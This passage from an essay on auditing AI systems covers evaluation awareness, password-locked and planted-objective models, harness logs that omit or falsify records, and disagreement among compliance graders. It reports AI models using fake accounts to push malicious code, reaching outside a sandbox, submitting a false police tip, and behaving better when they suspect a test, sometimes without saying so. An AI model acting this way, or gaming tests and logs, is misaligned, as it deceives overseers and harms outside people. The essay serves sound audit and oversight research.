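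Even with perfect exclusion, a model might work out part of the method from ordinary biology, or a user could paste the missing text into the prompt or let the model search the web. But exclusion has an advantage over unlearning, because a little further training may sometimes restore unlearned knowledge but can't restore what the model never learned.

If evidence of this kind lowered π from 10 to 2 percent, and the same search, with its 30 percent chance of missing the ability, found nothing, the probability that the ability is present would fall to about 0.6 percent. The two kinds of evidence support each other because they can fail for different reasons. But a dishonest developer could undermine both by falsifying the records and concealing the ability.

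### An inability claim an auditor could sign

The company with the hacking claim could replace "our model is too weak to be dangerous" with a report of a search:

> Between 1 and 28 November, a team of six that met skill standard S spent 900 paid hours and $150,000 of computing trying to raise the score of version 4.1 of our model on the 100 hacking tasks in set T. They worked on a copy trained not to refuse and used the prompts, tools and training methods in annex B. Their best score was 12, counting every doubtful attempt as a success. Our policy sets the danger threshold at 50 and requires a safety margin of 30. In a blind trial, the same team recovered the hidden ability in 18 of 20 locked models.

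The auditor can confirm the score by repeating the best method. Annex B should include training on correct solutions to tasks of the same kind as those in set T, since this was the method that worked in the auditing games. But the solutions must come from outside set T. In the noughts and crosses test, most models trained on one winning game scored nearly 100 percent, because the opponent always played the same way and the models could repeat the winning moves.

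The locked models give a rough estimate of β. Two misses in 20 are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 28 percent, at 95 percent confidence, and that figure applies only to abilities hidden in the same way. Someone other than the search team has to build the models and keep the passwords.

The auditor can confirm that 12 is more than 30 points below 50, but whether 30 is enough is a matter of judgment. Software that the lower-scoring tests had left out raised GPT-4 Turbo's score on memory flaws by 66 points and GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by 37, so a margin of 30 would have been too small in both cases. A company may therefore gain more by adding tools to annex B than by widening the margin.

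The claim should also name the events that require a new search, such as the publication of much better hacking tools or any change in what users can do to the model. For example, if the company publishes weights it had kept private, attackers can spend far more than 900 hours on training methods that annex B did not include.

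## What if the system can tell that it is being tested?

The PCAOB treats watching people work as limited evidence. An auditor may stand in the furniture maker's warehouse while the staff count the stock, but paragraph .16 of AS 1105 warns that being watched may change how they count. A clerk who usually guesses what is in a sealed box may open it when the auditor is there. The auditor can allow for this by coming back later and counting some of the boxes alone.

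Most tests of AI systems rely on observation, often with no separate evidence to check afterwards. The tester sends a request, sees what the model does and assumes that it would do the same for a customer. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, undermines that assumption. *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025) uses "awareness" only to describe what a model's responses suggest, without implying any analogy with human awareness.

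### A precise answer to the wrong question

Suppose a model gives harmful help in 0.1 percent of the conversations it takes for tests and in 2 percent of all others. It recognises 90 percent of test conversations as tests, and it mistakes 10 percent of real conversations for tests. Its failure rates are then

in the test: 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%

in use: 0.1 × 0.1% + 0.9 × 2% = 1.81%

The auditor's 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.4 percent with 10,000 test conversations, and from 0.28 to 0.30 percent with a million. Neither interval includes 1.81 percent, and the larger test only makes the auditor more confident in the wrong figure. This is nonsampling risk, because the error comes from the procedure.

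More generally, let *r* be the share of test conversations that the model takes for tests and *f* the share of real ones. Let *a* be its failure rate when it suspects a test and *u* its failure rate when it doesn't. Then

rate in use − rate in test = (*r* − *f*) × (*u* − *a*)

The error disappears if the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test. It also disappears if *r* equals *f*, as it would for a model that suspected a test in every conversation, including the real ones. If *a* is larger than *u*, the test makes the system look worse than it is. An auditor therefore needs to know both how often the model suspects a test and how that suspicion changes its behaviour.

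### How often do models recognise tests?

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of how well models can tell tests from real use, by asking nine leading models to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best scores were 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agent transcripts. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

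Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 models and 746 newer transcripts, choosing up to five questions that worked best for each model. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone in a few months from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models.

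Whether a model labels a transcript as a test depends a good deal on the question it is asked. GPT-5.4 almost never labelled transcripts from two work-related benchmarks as tests when Li and colleagues asked about the motive behind them, but it nearly always did when they asked where the transcripts came from. Asking may also lead a model to call something a test when it otherwise would not. In a comparison of six models, about half of all answers labelled real coding sessions as tests.

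Li and colleagues treat a model's ability to recognise a test when asked as an upper limit on what it would notice unprompted. The usual lower limit comes from having another model search its written reasoning for remarks about being tested. Alignment evaluations test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, often by giving it an opportunity to misbehave. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such an evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

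Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from Mythos 5.2 as low, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). But Anthropic also found that the model said it suspected it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, and acknowledged that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

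The 96 percent is a generous value for *r*, because considering that something might be a test is weaker than concluding that it is. Nobody can calculate how misleading the tests were without *f*, how often the same model suspects a test when it is dealing with customers. But an auditor can work out the worst case for the model's failure rate when it suspects nothing. Suppose a model mentions a possible test in 960 of 1,000 scenarios and misbehaves in 30. If the failures are spread evenly, its failure rate when it suspects nothing is 3 percent. If all 30 fall among the 40 scenarios in which it mentioned no test, that rate is 75 percent.

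The auditor can find out which by examining those 40 separately. But frequent suspicion leaves a much smaller useful sample. Even if all 40 are clean, they rule out only failure rates above about 7 percent, whereas 1,000 clean scenarios would have ruled out anything above 0.3 percent.

This calculation also assumes that a model has not recognised a test if it doesn't mention one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites AISI's results for two of Anthropic's models to show why that assumption is unsafe. When AISI asked after each interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of tests and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5 percent. Yet the share of interactions in which the model mentioned a test unprompted fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent. An auditor who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the newer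 model recognised fewer tests.

A model may still behave differently in tests after mentions of testing are removed from its reasoning. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, studied two models trained to add optional labels called type hints to their code more often in tests than in ordinary use. They resampled the models' reasoning until no detectable mention of a test remained. One model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and the other 65 points more often.

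### Does recognition change what a model does?

Researchers disagree about this, partly because they have studied different models. Abdelnabi and Salem trained a simple classifier to detect, from a model's internal activity, when its reasoning touched on being tested. They then edited the model's weights to strengthen or weaken that signal. When they weakened it, Qwen3-32B carried out 42 percent of harmful tasks with realistic details, instead of 20 percent, which is the result an auditor would fear most. But QwQ-32B carried out more of these tasks when they strengthened the signal, 56 percent instead of 36, perhaps because a harmful task seems harmless if it is only an exercise.

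In a simpler experiment, described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) told models that they were being tested. The task offered an easy way to cheat, and peralice added one sentence at the start saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53 percent. Peralice calls the work very tentative, as it took a couple of days and tested one sentence in one obviously artificial setting.

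OpenAI's researchers got a different result in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, where agents met warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for changed its performance substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right or wrong. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

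Other work also suggests that a model's belief about what a test rewards matters more than whether it recognises the test. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates cases where Qwen3-32B reasons that a request tests its ability to follow instructions from cases where it reasons that the request tests its limits. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often in the first case. The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 (2026), in *当AI学会“看人下菜碟”*, describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The two organisations trained copies of a late version of OpenAI's o3 on documents with opposite accounts of what its grader rewarded. The copy trained on descriptions of a grader that rewarded finishing the task, even by lying, broke a promise to its supervisor in 87 percent of cases, compared with 9 percent for the copy trained on descriptions of a grader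 that rewarded honesty.

Some studies find little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an earlier study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap in compliance above 1 percent. Donnelly and colleagues cite another study in which adding or deleting remarks about being tested changed the answers of openly available models only slightly, if at all.

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) warns that evaluation awareness can turn safety scores into "optimistic upper bounds". The OpenAI result shows that a score can also be too pessimistic. An auditor can't correct for evaluation awareness by adding a standard margin to every failure rate, because even the direction of the correction depends on the model and the test.

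### When the evidence supports two explanations

In July 2026, during one of AISI's tests of hacking ability, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), it used fake accounts to press a software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether this was because their training had improved or because they detected that they were being tested.

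The same doubt applies to a later result. In Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment), Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 percent. Either better training or better recognition of the test could explain the drop. AS 1105 requires an auditor who doubts the reliability of evidence to do whatever further work is needed to resolve the doubt, and running the same scenarios again would not resolve this one.

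Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour, which deserves less weight if the model suspects a test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident in simulation for AISI and found that Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault even when the model reasons that the situation is simulated. This seems right, because a model that wrongly dismisses real people as simulated could make the same mistake in real use.

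Some evaluators already limit their conclusions because models can recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own tests unreliable. According to the online review *where we are on evaluation awareness*, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that Opus 4.6 could not be hiding harmful goals and rated its agreement "Uncertain". METR reasoned that an artificial temptation is less informative when the model can recognise it as artificial.

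### More realistic tests

Removing clues that a request is a test can help, but it may not stop a system from suspecting one. Test writers often use invented names and web addresses, and Abdelnabi and Salem found that obviously fictional addresses made remarks about testing more common. However, 43 percent of the passages in which QwQ-32B reasoned about being tested came from the versions of the requests with plausible names and addresses.

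A tester can instead start from real conversations. OpenAI researchers have proposed deleting the last reply from a real conversation and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues tested a version of this in which they replaced up to nine of the final messages. Differences due to the original model remained however many messages they replaced. All the models they asked, whichever company made them, rated conversations with Claude as more like real use than those with GPT or Gemini. An auditor should therefore use conversations that an earlier version of the same model had with customers, if the company has them.

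Realistic tests can also be dangerous. A hacking test with a working internet connection is more convincing than one isolated from the internet, but it can hurt people outside the test, as the Mythos 5 incident showed. The more dangerous the behaviour, the riskier it is to give the system a real opportunity to carry it out. An auditor can test a chatbot that answers questions about refunds by sending requests from ordinary customer accounts, but a test of an agent that might attack a power company has to be partly artificial.

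### Looking at real use

An auditor can avoid this problem by reviewing what the system did for customers, since none of that work was staged. Hsu and Arnesen's comparison shows how to use such a review to check the tests. The auditor picks a decision that arises in both tests and real use, such as whether an agent stops at a warning, and compares how often the system gets it right in each. If the rates agree, the auditor has some reason to trust the test for similar decisions that are too rare to find in real use.

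A model can still mistake a real user for a tester. Donnelly and colleagues found that in a sample of real chatbot conversations, the reasoning of an ordinary model, Qwen3.5-27B, raised the possibility that it was being tested 9.5 percent of the time. This doesn't invalidate the evidence, because those conversations are part of real use and should be counted when calculating the failure rate.

The main limits on reviewing real use are timing and rarity. Before release, the only real use to review is by the company's own staff, and after release, any harm the auditor finds has already happened. A model that would misbehave only when given a particular opportunity might not get one for months, and its clean record until then would not show what it would do when it did.

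### Evidence from inside the model

An auditor with black-box access can send a system inputs and read its outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor examine and alter the weights and the internal activity that produces each answer. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that white-box access allows stronger attacks, closer study of how the model works, and further training to bring out hidden behaviour. They also want auditors to see documentation, code, training data and other material outside the model. *Evaluation Awareness*, a policy paper from the think tank IAPS, recommends standard arrangements for giving outside evaluators meaningful access.

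Testers with white-box access can suppress evaluation awareness directly and run the test again. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes how Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic found internal features that had become more active during alignment training, several of them associated with fake or suspicious content, and turned some of these features down. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, which suggests that the ordinary test had made it look better than it was. This experiment is an attempt to measure *u* in the formula above directly.

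The failure rate may rise for other reasons. A feature that responds to suspicious content may also help the model notice a scam, so turning it down could cause misbehaviour that has nothing to do with tests. Heidari and colleagues found that strong changes such as these could damage a model's general performance, and one of their models returned empty answers. An auditor should turn down some unrelated features by the same amount and check whether the failure rate rises just as much.

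Auditors might also read a model's internal activity without changing it. Heidari and colleagues used probes on six open models, and in each one the best probe could partly separate test prompts from real ones. But its score for a prompt barely correlated with whether the model mentioned being tested, and in four of the six models the correlation was no better than for a randomly chosen signal. Either the models recognised tests far more often than they mentioned them, or the probes were detecting something else, such as the style of exam questions. The study can't show which, because nobody knew whether a model had recognised a test in any particular case.

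### Searching for a planted objective

Researchers have also tried white-box methods on the harder problem of identifying a model's objective. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) planted an objective in a model and asked four teams to find it. The researchers gave the model documents describing supposed quirks of reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. One supposed quirk was a preference for chocolate in recipes. They trained the model to exploit these quirks and to conceal that it was doing so.

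Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the objective. Their methods included searching the data, attacking the model with unusual prompts, and breaking its internal activity into features a person can interpret. The fourth team could only send requests to the model and did not find the objective.

This is encouraging but limited evidence for white-box access. Three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 37 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the comparison can't show which mattered more. The game also had no control model without a hidden problem, so it can't provide a false alarm rate. That gap is serious because the later search for sandbagging produced many false alarms.

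Automated auditors allow many more trials. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) consists of 56 models. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret political loyalty, and denies it when asked. An AI agent investigates each model with a chosen set of tools. Several tools that worked well on their own did not help the agent. It did best with black-box tools, especially ones that used other models to produce varied prompts. White-box access therefore does not guarantee a better audit, because the investigator also has to know how to use it.

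### Do internal methods have known error rates?

A critic could say that evidence from inside a model isn't ready for an audit. Accountants know roughly how the letters they send to customers about debts can go wrong. But when a probe finds no sign that a model suspects a test, nobody can say how often such results are wrong. An auditor can use a method with an unknown error rate to decide where to look, but can't base an opinion on it.

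One way to measure the error rate is to plant faults, as Donnelly and colleagues did for evaluation awareness. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 invented documents about a company whose models add the symbol § to an answer whenever they believe they are being tested. Further training discouraged the model from discussing tests or the symbol in its reasoning. The symbol then served as a label for whether the model believed it was being tested, which real models never provide. When the researchers stated in the instructions that the conversation was an evaluation, the symbol became far more common, rising from 5 to 94 percent of answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

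Donnelly and colleagues then tried three families of methods on the model's internal activity from before the symbol appeared: ten probes, a technique that translates internal activity into words, and a second model trained to answer questions about that activity. The methods had no information about what the symbol meant. None consistently beat chance, although the setting was, in the researchers' view, easy in several respects.

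The objection is right about these methods today, but their reliability can be measured. Labelling individual answers also makes trials much easier, because one model can supply thousands of answers. Catching 59 out of 59 recognised tests would be enough to show, with 95 percent confidence, that a detector misses at most 5 percent of them. The auditor would also need a similar number of answers given when the model did not suspect a test, to measure false alarms. All the answers would come from one model, so the result might not hold for another.

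A planted fault may also differ from a natural one. When its instructions didn't say that it was being evaluated, Donnelly and colleagues' model used its symbol on nearly all the questions in a general knowledge exam but on very few harmful requests, so their trial is mainly about recognising exam questions. In *AuditBench*, success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, which was easier to find when they had used invented documents than when they had trained the model on examples of it. An auditor who reports an error rate should therefore say what kind of fault it was measured on and not assume that it applies to natural faults.

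The need for better methods is growing. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report, based on AISI's pre-release tests, that many of the properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening, some faster than the team had expected. Readable reasoning is one source of evidence that auditors have had with almost no extra work.

### Mathematical proof

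A proof of how a system behaves on every possible input would hold whether or not the system could tell it was being tested, because it would cover both tests and real use. A cryptographic proof that a provider ran a particular model is different, because it does not show how the model behaves.

Such proofs exist for small networks. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) verified properties of networks designed to help aircraft avoid collisions, each with 300 simple computing units. For example, they proved that a network's score for one piece of advice would always stay below a fixed limit when the other aircraft was far away and much slower. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved minimum accuracy rates for tiny networks, built like language models, that pick the largest number from a short list.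 They shortened the proofs by using what they understood about how the networks worked, but shorter proofs tended to guarantee less.

One obstacle to doing this for a chatbot is the number of possible inputs. There are about 17 million possible lists of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, so a computer can check every one. A request of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^470 possible versions, which is too many to check one by one. A proof has to cover them by reasoning about the network's structure, and nobody understands a large model well enough to do that for its general behaviour.

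The other obstacle, which would remain even with unlimited computing power, is that a proof needs a mathematical condition that is true or false of every output. "The largest number in the list" and "below a fixed limit" have exact definitions, but "helps somebody make a biological weapon" does not. The company could instead prove that a grader would never score any of the system's outputs as harmful. But an output that the grader misjudged would meet the proven condition and still be harmful, so the auditor would have to test the grader by sampling, and the result would be uncertain.

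## Can compliance with a written policy be audited?

A firm's policy might require a person to approve every external email its AI agent sends, and forbid the agent from disclosing identifying information in any email. An auditor can check compliance with the first rule from records, if the relevant systems keep them. To check the second, somebody has to read each email and decide whether a phrase such as "the only dentist in the village" identifies a person. Most written policies contain both kinds of rule, so an auditor has to sort them before testing compliance.

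### One email rule, five states of the evidence

Zhao and colleagues work through their claim about the March emails using a constructed case in which no agent ran. Before the agent sends an attachment outside the firm, a person must have approved a grant, which is the server's permission to send that file to that recipient. The auditor compares the server's log with the agent's log and the mail gateway's log. The gateway also computes a hash of every attachment, a short code that changes if the file changes.

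Whether the claim is supported, contradicted or undecidable depends on what the auditor has:

1. The auditor has only the agent's settings, which allow it to email any address and include an approval step. Settings don't show what the agent sent in March, so the claim is undecidable.
2. For an email of 4 March, the three logs agree. The server logged a person's approval at 10:02:11, and the gateway delivered the same file to the same recipient four seconds later. This email met the policy, but the auditor still has to match all the others.
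3. On 6 March, the agent emailed a file to a press address after a user confirmed it in the chat window. The server's log is complete for the period and contains no grant for this email, which contradicts the claim for the whole month.
4. For another email, the agent's log names no grant, and the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its storage. Somebody may have approved a grant, so this email is undecidable. The auditor reports the lost log as a separate problem.
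5. The agent's log has a valid signature and lists three emails, but the gateway shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth by a route it doesn't log, the log may have dropped it, or a person may have used the same account. This email is undecidable until another record shows who sent it.

The email of 6 March violated the policy because the policy requires a grant from the server, and there wasn't one. This verdict is the hardest to accept, because many people would say that the user did approve the email. But the confirmation shows only that the agent's own interface recorded an event under the user's account. The user may still have meant to send the file, since the verdict covers only compliance with the policy.

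### Two histories, one set of records

Zhao and colleagues prove that some gaps in the evidence make it impossible to support a claim of compliance. They treat the agent and the team that runs it as one party, and assume that this party may leave actions out of its log but never invents any. They also assume that independent systems, such as a gateway, accurately record whatever passes through them. A decision rule is sound if it never yields "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

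Suppose the agent's log shows two emails, both with valid grants. The agent may have sent only those two, or it may have also sent a third without a grant and left it out of the log. An auditor who has only this log sees the same records in both cases, so a given rule must lead to the same verdict. The only sound verdict is "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong if the agent sent the third email and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't.

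The argument also works with probabilities, so it doesn't depend on a standard of certainty, which a financial auditor might call too strict because no audit meets it. If both histories would produce exactly the same records, those records can't make one more likely relative to the other. Any confidence that the third email doesn't exist has to come from somewhere else, such as the team's reputation.

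The proof implies three conditions for supporting the claim. One is coverage, which requires evidence that no actions are missing from the agent's log. A gateway's log can provide this evidence if it is complete and every external email has to pass through the gateway. The auditor then checks that every external email in either log also appears in the other.

The records must also tie the approval to the exact action. If only the agent's software recorded the approval, or if the server's log omits the recipient, the records could be the same even if the person had approved something else. Zhao and colleagues point out that a draft internet standard for agents requires logs to include the requested action but does not require details such as the recipient. A log that meets the standard could therefore fail to tie the approval to the exact action.

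Finally, the records must be complete, and tamper-proofing doesn't ensure that. A signature shows who supplied the entries. In a hash chain, each entry contains a hash of the one before, so an outsider who holds a copy of a recent hash can detect later changes to the entries it covers. Both methods protect existing entries, but neither reveals an email that the agent never logged. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends detailed agent logs with protection against tampering. These are useful, but to find omissions an auditor also needs a record that the agent doesn't write.

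These conditions are necessary but may not be sufficient. In the email case, other teams at the same firm run the server and the gateway, and Zhao and colleagues assume these teams are independent of the agent's team. An auditor who suspects the whole firm would need records from outside it, perhaps from the recipients' mail systems.

### When the agent's software writes the log

The software that runs an agent, called a harness, passes messages between the model and its tools. It often writes the only record of what happened. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave one coding harness a hash chain over its own record, then made the harness write false records in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain exposed none of the 28, while a log outside the harness exposed all of them.

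The hash chain's failure was predictable, because nobody changed the records after the harness wrote them. More worryingly, Dai and colleagues examined 16 ordinary agent frameworks and found that none kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework itself. Records can also be incomplete without dishonesty. When a model sends several tool calls in one reply, the harness SWE-agent refuses the reply and saves neither the reply nor its refusal. For this or one other reason, it lost replies in 19 of 28 runs.

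Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second one. Dai and colleagues altered one item in each of 115 records and asked readers which records looked altered. One model flagged 49 percent of the altered records and 5 percent of the originals. A majority vote of three people flagged 37 percent and 10 percent. Yet in 74 to 91 percent of runs, the models could correctly identify from the record what fault the agent had been trying to fix. A record can therefore be good enough to explain a run and still contain a falsehood that most readers miss.

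The outside log records the messages the harness exchanges with the model, the processes it starts and the files it changes. A program compares this log with the harness's record in both directions. In a test with rules fixed before the runs, the program found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. If those records count as independent trials, this rules out a false alarm rate above about 3.5 percent.

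Recording both messages and processes helps when the harness gives false information to the model too. In one experiment, the harness changed failed software tests into passes before the model saw the results. The log of messages recorded the false results, but the log of processes contained the exit code from each failed test program. This revealed the change in all 11 runs where the harness had a failure to change.

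The method can miss some attacks. Dai and colleagues gave a model the checking rules and asked it to insert sentences that the program would miss. The original rules caught all 65 attempts that used new text but missed all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from the record. A stricter version then caught all 50 attempts in a second round. The tests covered only five harnesses and tasks of up to seven minutes, and they mostly assumed an honest operator, though in one set of runs the model provider's own copies of all 708 calls matched the outside log.

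*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) calls an audit based on self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence". This is a little too strong, because a company's own log can be good evidence against it. If an agent's log records an email it sent without approval, the auditor has most of the evidence needed to contradict a claim that the agent complied with the policy.

### How late a violation can surface

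On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude had acted on real websites in ways it should not have. In some cases it submitted a sensitive form, and in others it got round a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact.

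An independent record of an AI system's actions can go unused for weeks. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police site, it filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police learned of this only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip in the site's records, where it was marked as spam.

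The police record was the kind of evidence Zhao and colleagues want, because neither Claude nor Anthropic wrote it. It confirmed the event once Anthropic had pointed to it. But an auditor checking Claude's conduct in August would have had no reason to ask the Philadelphia police about spam. An agent that can visit any website may leave traces anywhere, so the auditor needs a record of the agent's traffic at the point where it leaves the company.

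Another search by Anthropic missed a break-in because it didn't cover all the relevant records. In July, the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and identified three break-ins to real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this scan omitted a set of transcripts. Anthropic came across them in August while assembling material for METR, the outside evaluator, and found a fourth break-in, which had happened in January.

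Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. This process found the four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding all four is a useful check on the method, but at 95 percent confidence it is compatible with missing up to about half of such incidents. Those four may also have been easier to find than any that remain.

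A firm can avoid some of this searching by enforcing the rule as well as recording compliance. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the gateway check for a grant before it delivers an email. An auditor could then test the gateway as a control by trying to send emails with no grant, with the wrong recipient and with an altered file. But blocking emails without grants would not have stopped the police form, because the agent sent it through a website.

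### Rules that somebody has to interpret

Zhao and colleagues say their method can't check rules such as "discloses no identifying information", because no field in a log shows whether the system complied. An auditor can still check part of such a rule against records. For example, a program could search 10,000 emails for the names and account numbers of the firm's clients. If it finds a client's name in 12 of them, the auditor has 12 probable violations to confirm. Somebody still has to judge whether any of the other 9,988 emails contains a combination of details that identifies someone.

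AI companies publish behaviour documents that contain many rules of this sort. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) carried out what they describe as the first systematic audit of models against their developers' own documents. They split documents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into 118 statements, such as one telling the model to be "rationally optimistic". A language model wrote test prompts for each statement, and the researchers kept 20 per statement. They collected answers from 16 models, and other language models judged whether each answer complied.

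The main measure was whether a company's model satisfied the company's own document, with the same model as the judge. Anthropic scored 81.6 percent, OpenAI 75.9 and Google 64. Google's document was a 2022 set of rules for Sparrow, an earlier research chatbot, so its lower score may not mean that Google broke a promise about its newer models.

Using the same model as both subject and judge makes this a minimum test. If a model fails its developer's document by its own judgement, something is wrong with the model, the document or the judging. A pass is much weaker evidence, because the model may repeat as judge a mistake it made as subject. Ahmed and colleagues partly addressed this by averaging the verdicts of judges from all three companies, which gave similar scores.

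The percentages also don't measure how often a model fails in ordinary use, because the researchers chose prompts that had produced a range of good and bad answers, and used the same number of prompts for every statement. A company's model that scored 82 percent on them could comply much more or less often when customers use it.

One low score came from the wording of OpenAI's document, under which models should try to prevent imminent harm but give only generic advice and disclaimers. The judges failed several models for explaining how to perform CPR, which could save a life. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that the judges had followed the narrow wording and missed the purpose. But they found it straightforward to judge a statement that refusals should typically be one sentence long and never preachy.

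### Do graders agree on what a policy requires?

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases where a written policy gives unclear or conflicting instructions. They took pairs of values from a list of 3,307, such as doing the task as asked and giving sound business advice, and had models write requests in which the two conflict. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph promising the board that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve costs, with no caveats.

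Zhang and colleagues measured how far twelve models' answers to the requests differed. They then gave three graders, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published description of how its models should behave. The graders judged whether answers from five OpenAI models complied. All five models passed on 76.1 percent of a random sample of the requests, and all five failed on 1.1 percent. On requests where the five disagreed strongly with one another, those figures were 17.9 percent and 5.1 percent.

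When every model fails to comply with a policy, the policy itself may be at fault. OpenAI's Spec told models to assume that users have good intentions, but also to avoid providing dangerous information. A model could break one of these instructions whether it answered or refused a borderline research question. An auditor can't fairly blame a model when no response could have satisfied the policy.

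The graders themselves often disagreed. Over 5,000 answers, Claude flagged 48.1 percent as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 36.5 percent and o3 35.5 percent. Pairs of graders agreed on 67.5 to 76.8 percent of answers, or 72 percent on average. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. Two graders who each flagged 40 percent of answers at random would agree 0.4² + 0.6² = 52 percent of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

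kappa = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If each verdict was either "flagged" or "not flagged", these rates imply that all three graders agreed on only about 58 percent of the answers.

Zhang and colleagues checked examples of disagreement and found that most came from different readings of the document and few from carelessness. In one, a parent asked for a home science course without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. o3 graded this as acceptable because nothing in the course was false, while Claude graded the omission as a breach of factual accuracy. A more capable grader would not necessarily settle this, because the document doesn't specify whether leaving out a fact counts as inaccuracy.

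Correcting for a grader's known error rates doesn't help here either. That correction works when experts have identified the true failures, but the experts might split in the same way. When graders disagree, the rule for combining their verdicts can affect the result more than the sample size does. Among the requests on which OpenAI's models differed most, all five models failed in 9.7 percent of cases when a majority of graders had to flag an answer, and in 49.4 percent when one grader's flag was enough.

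These requests were deliberately difficult, and graders would probably agree more often about ordinary conversations, so most of a policy may still be auditable. But the results show that when an auditor reports one grader's compliance rate on hard cases, the rate partly reflects how that grader interprets the policy.

### Rules and principles

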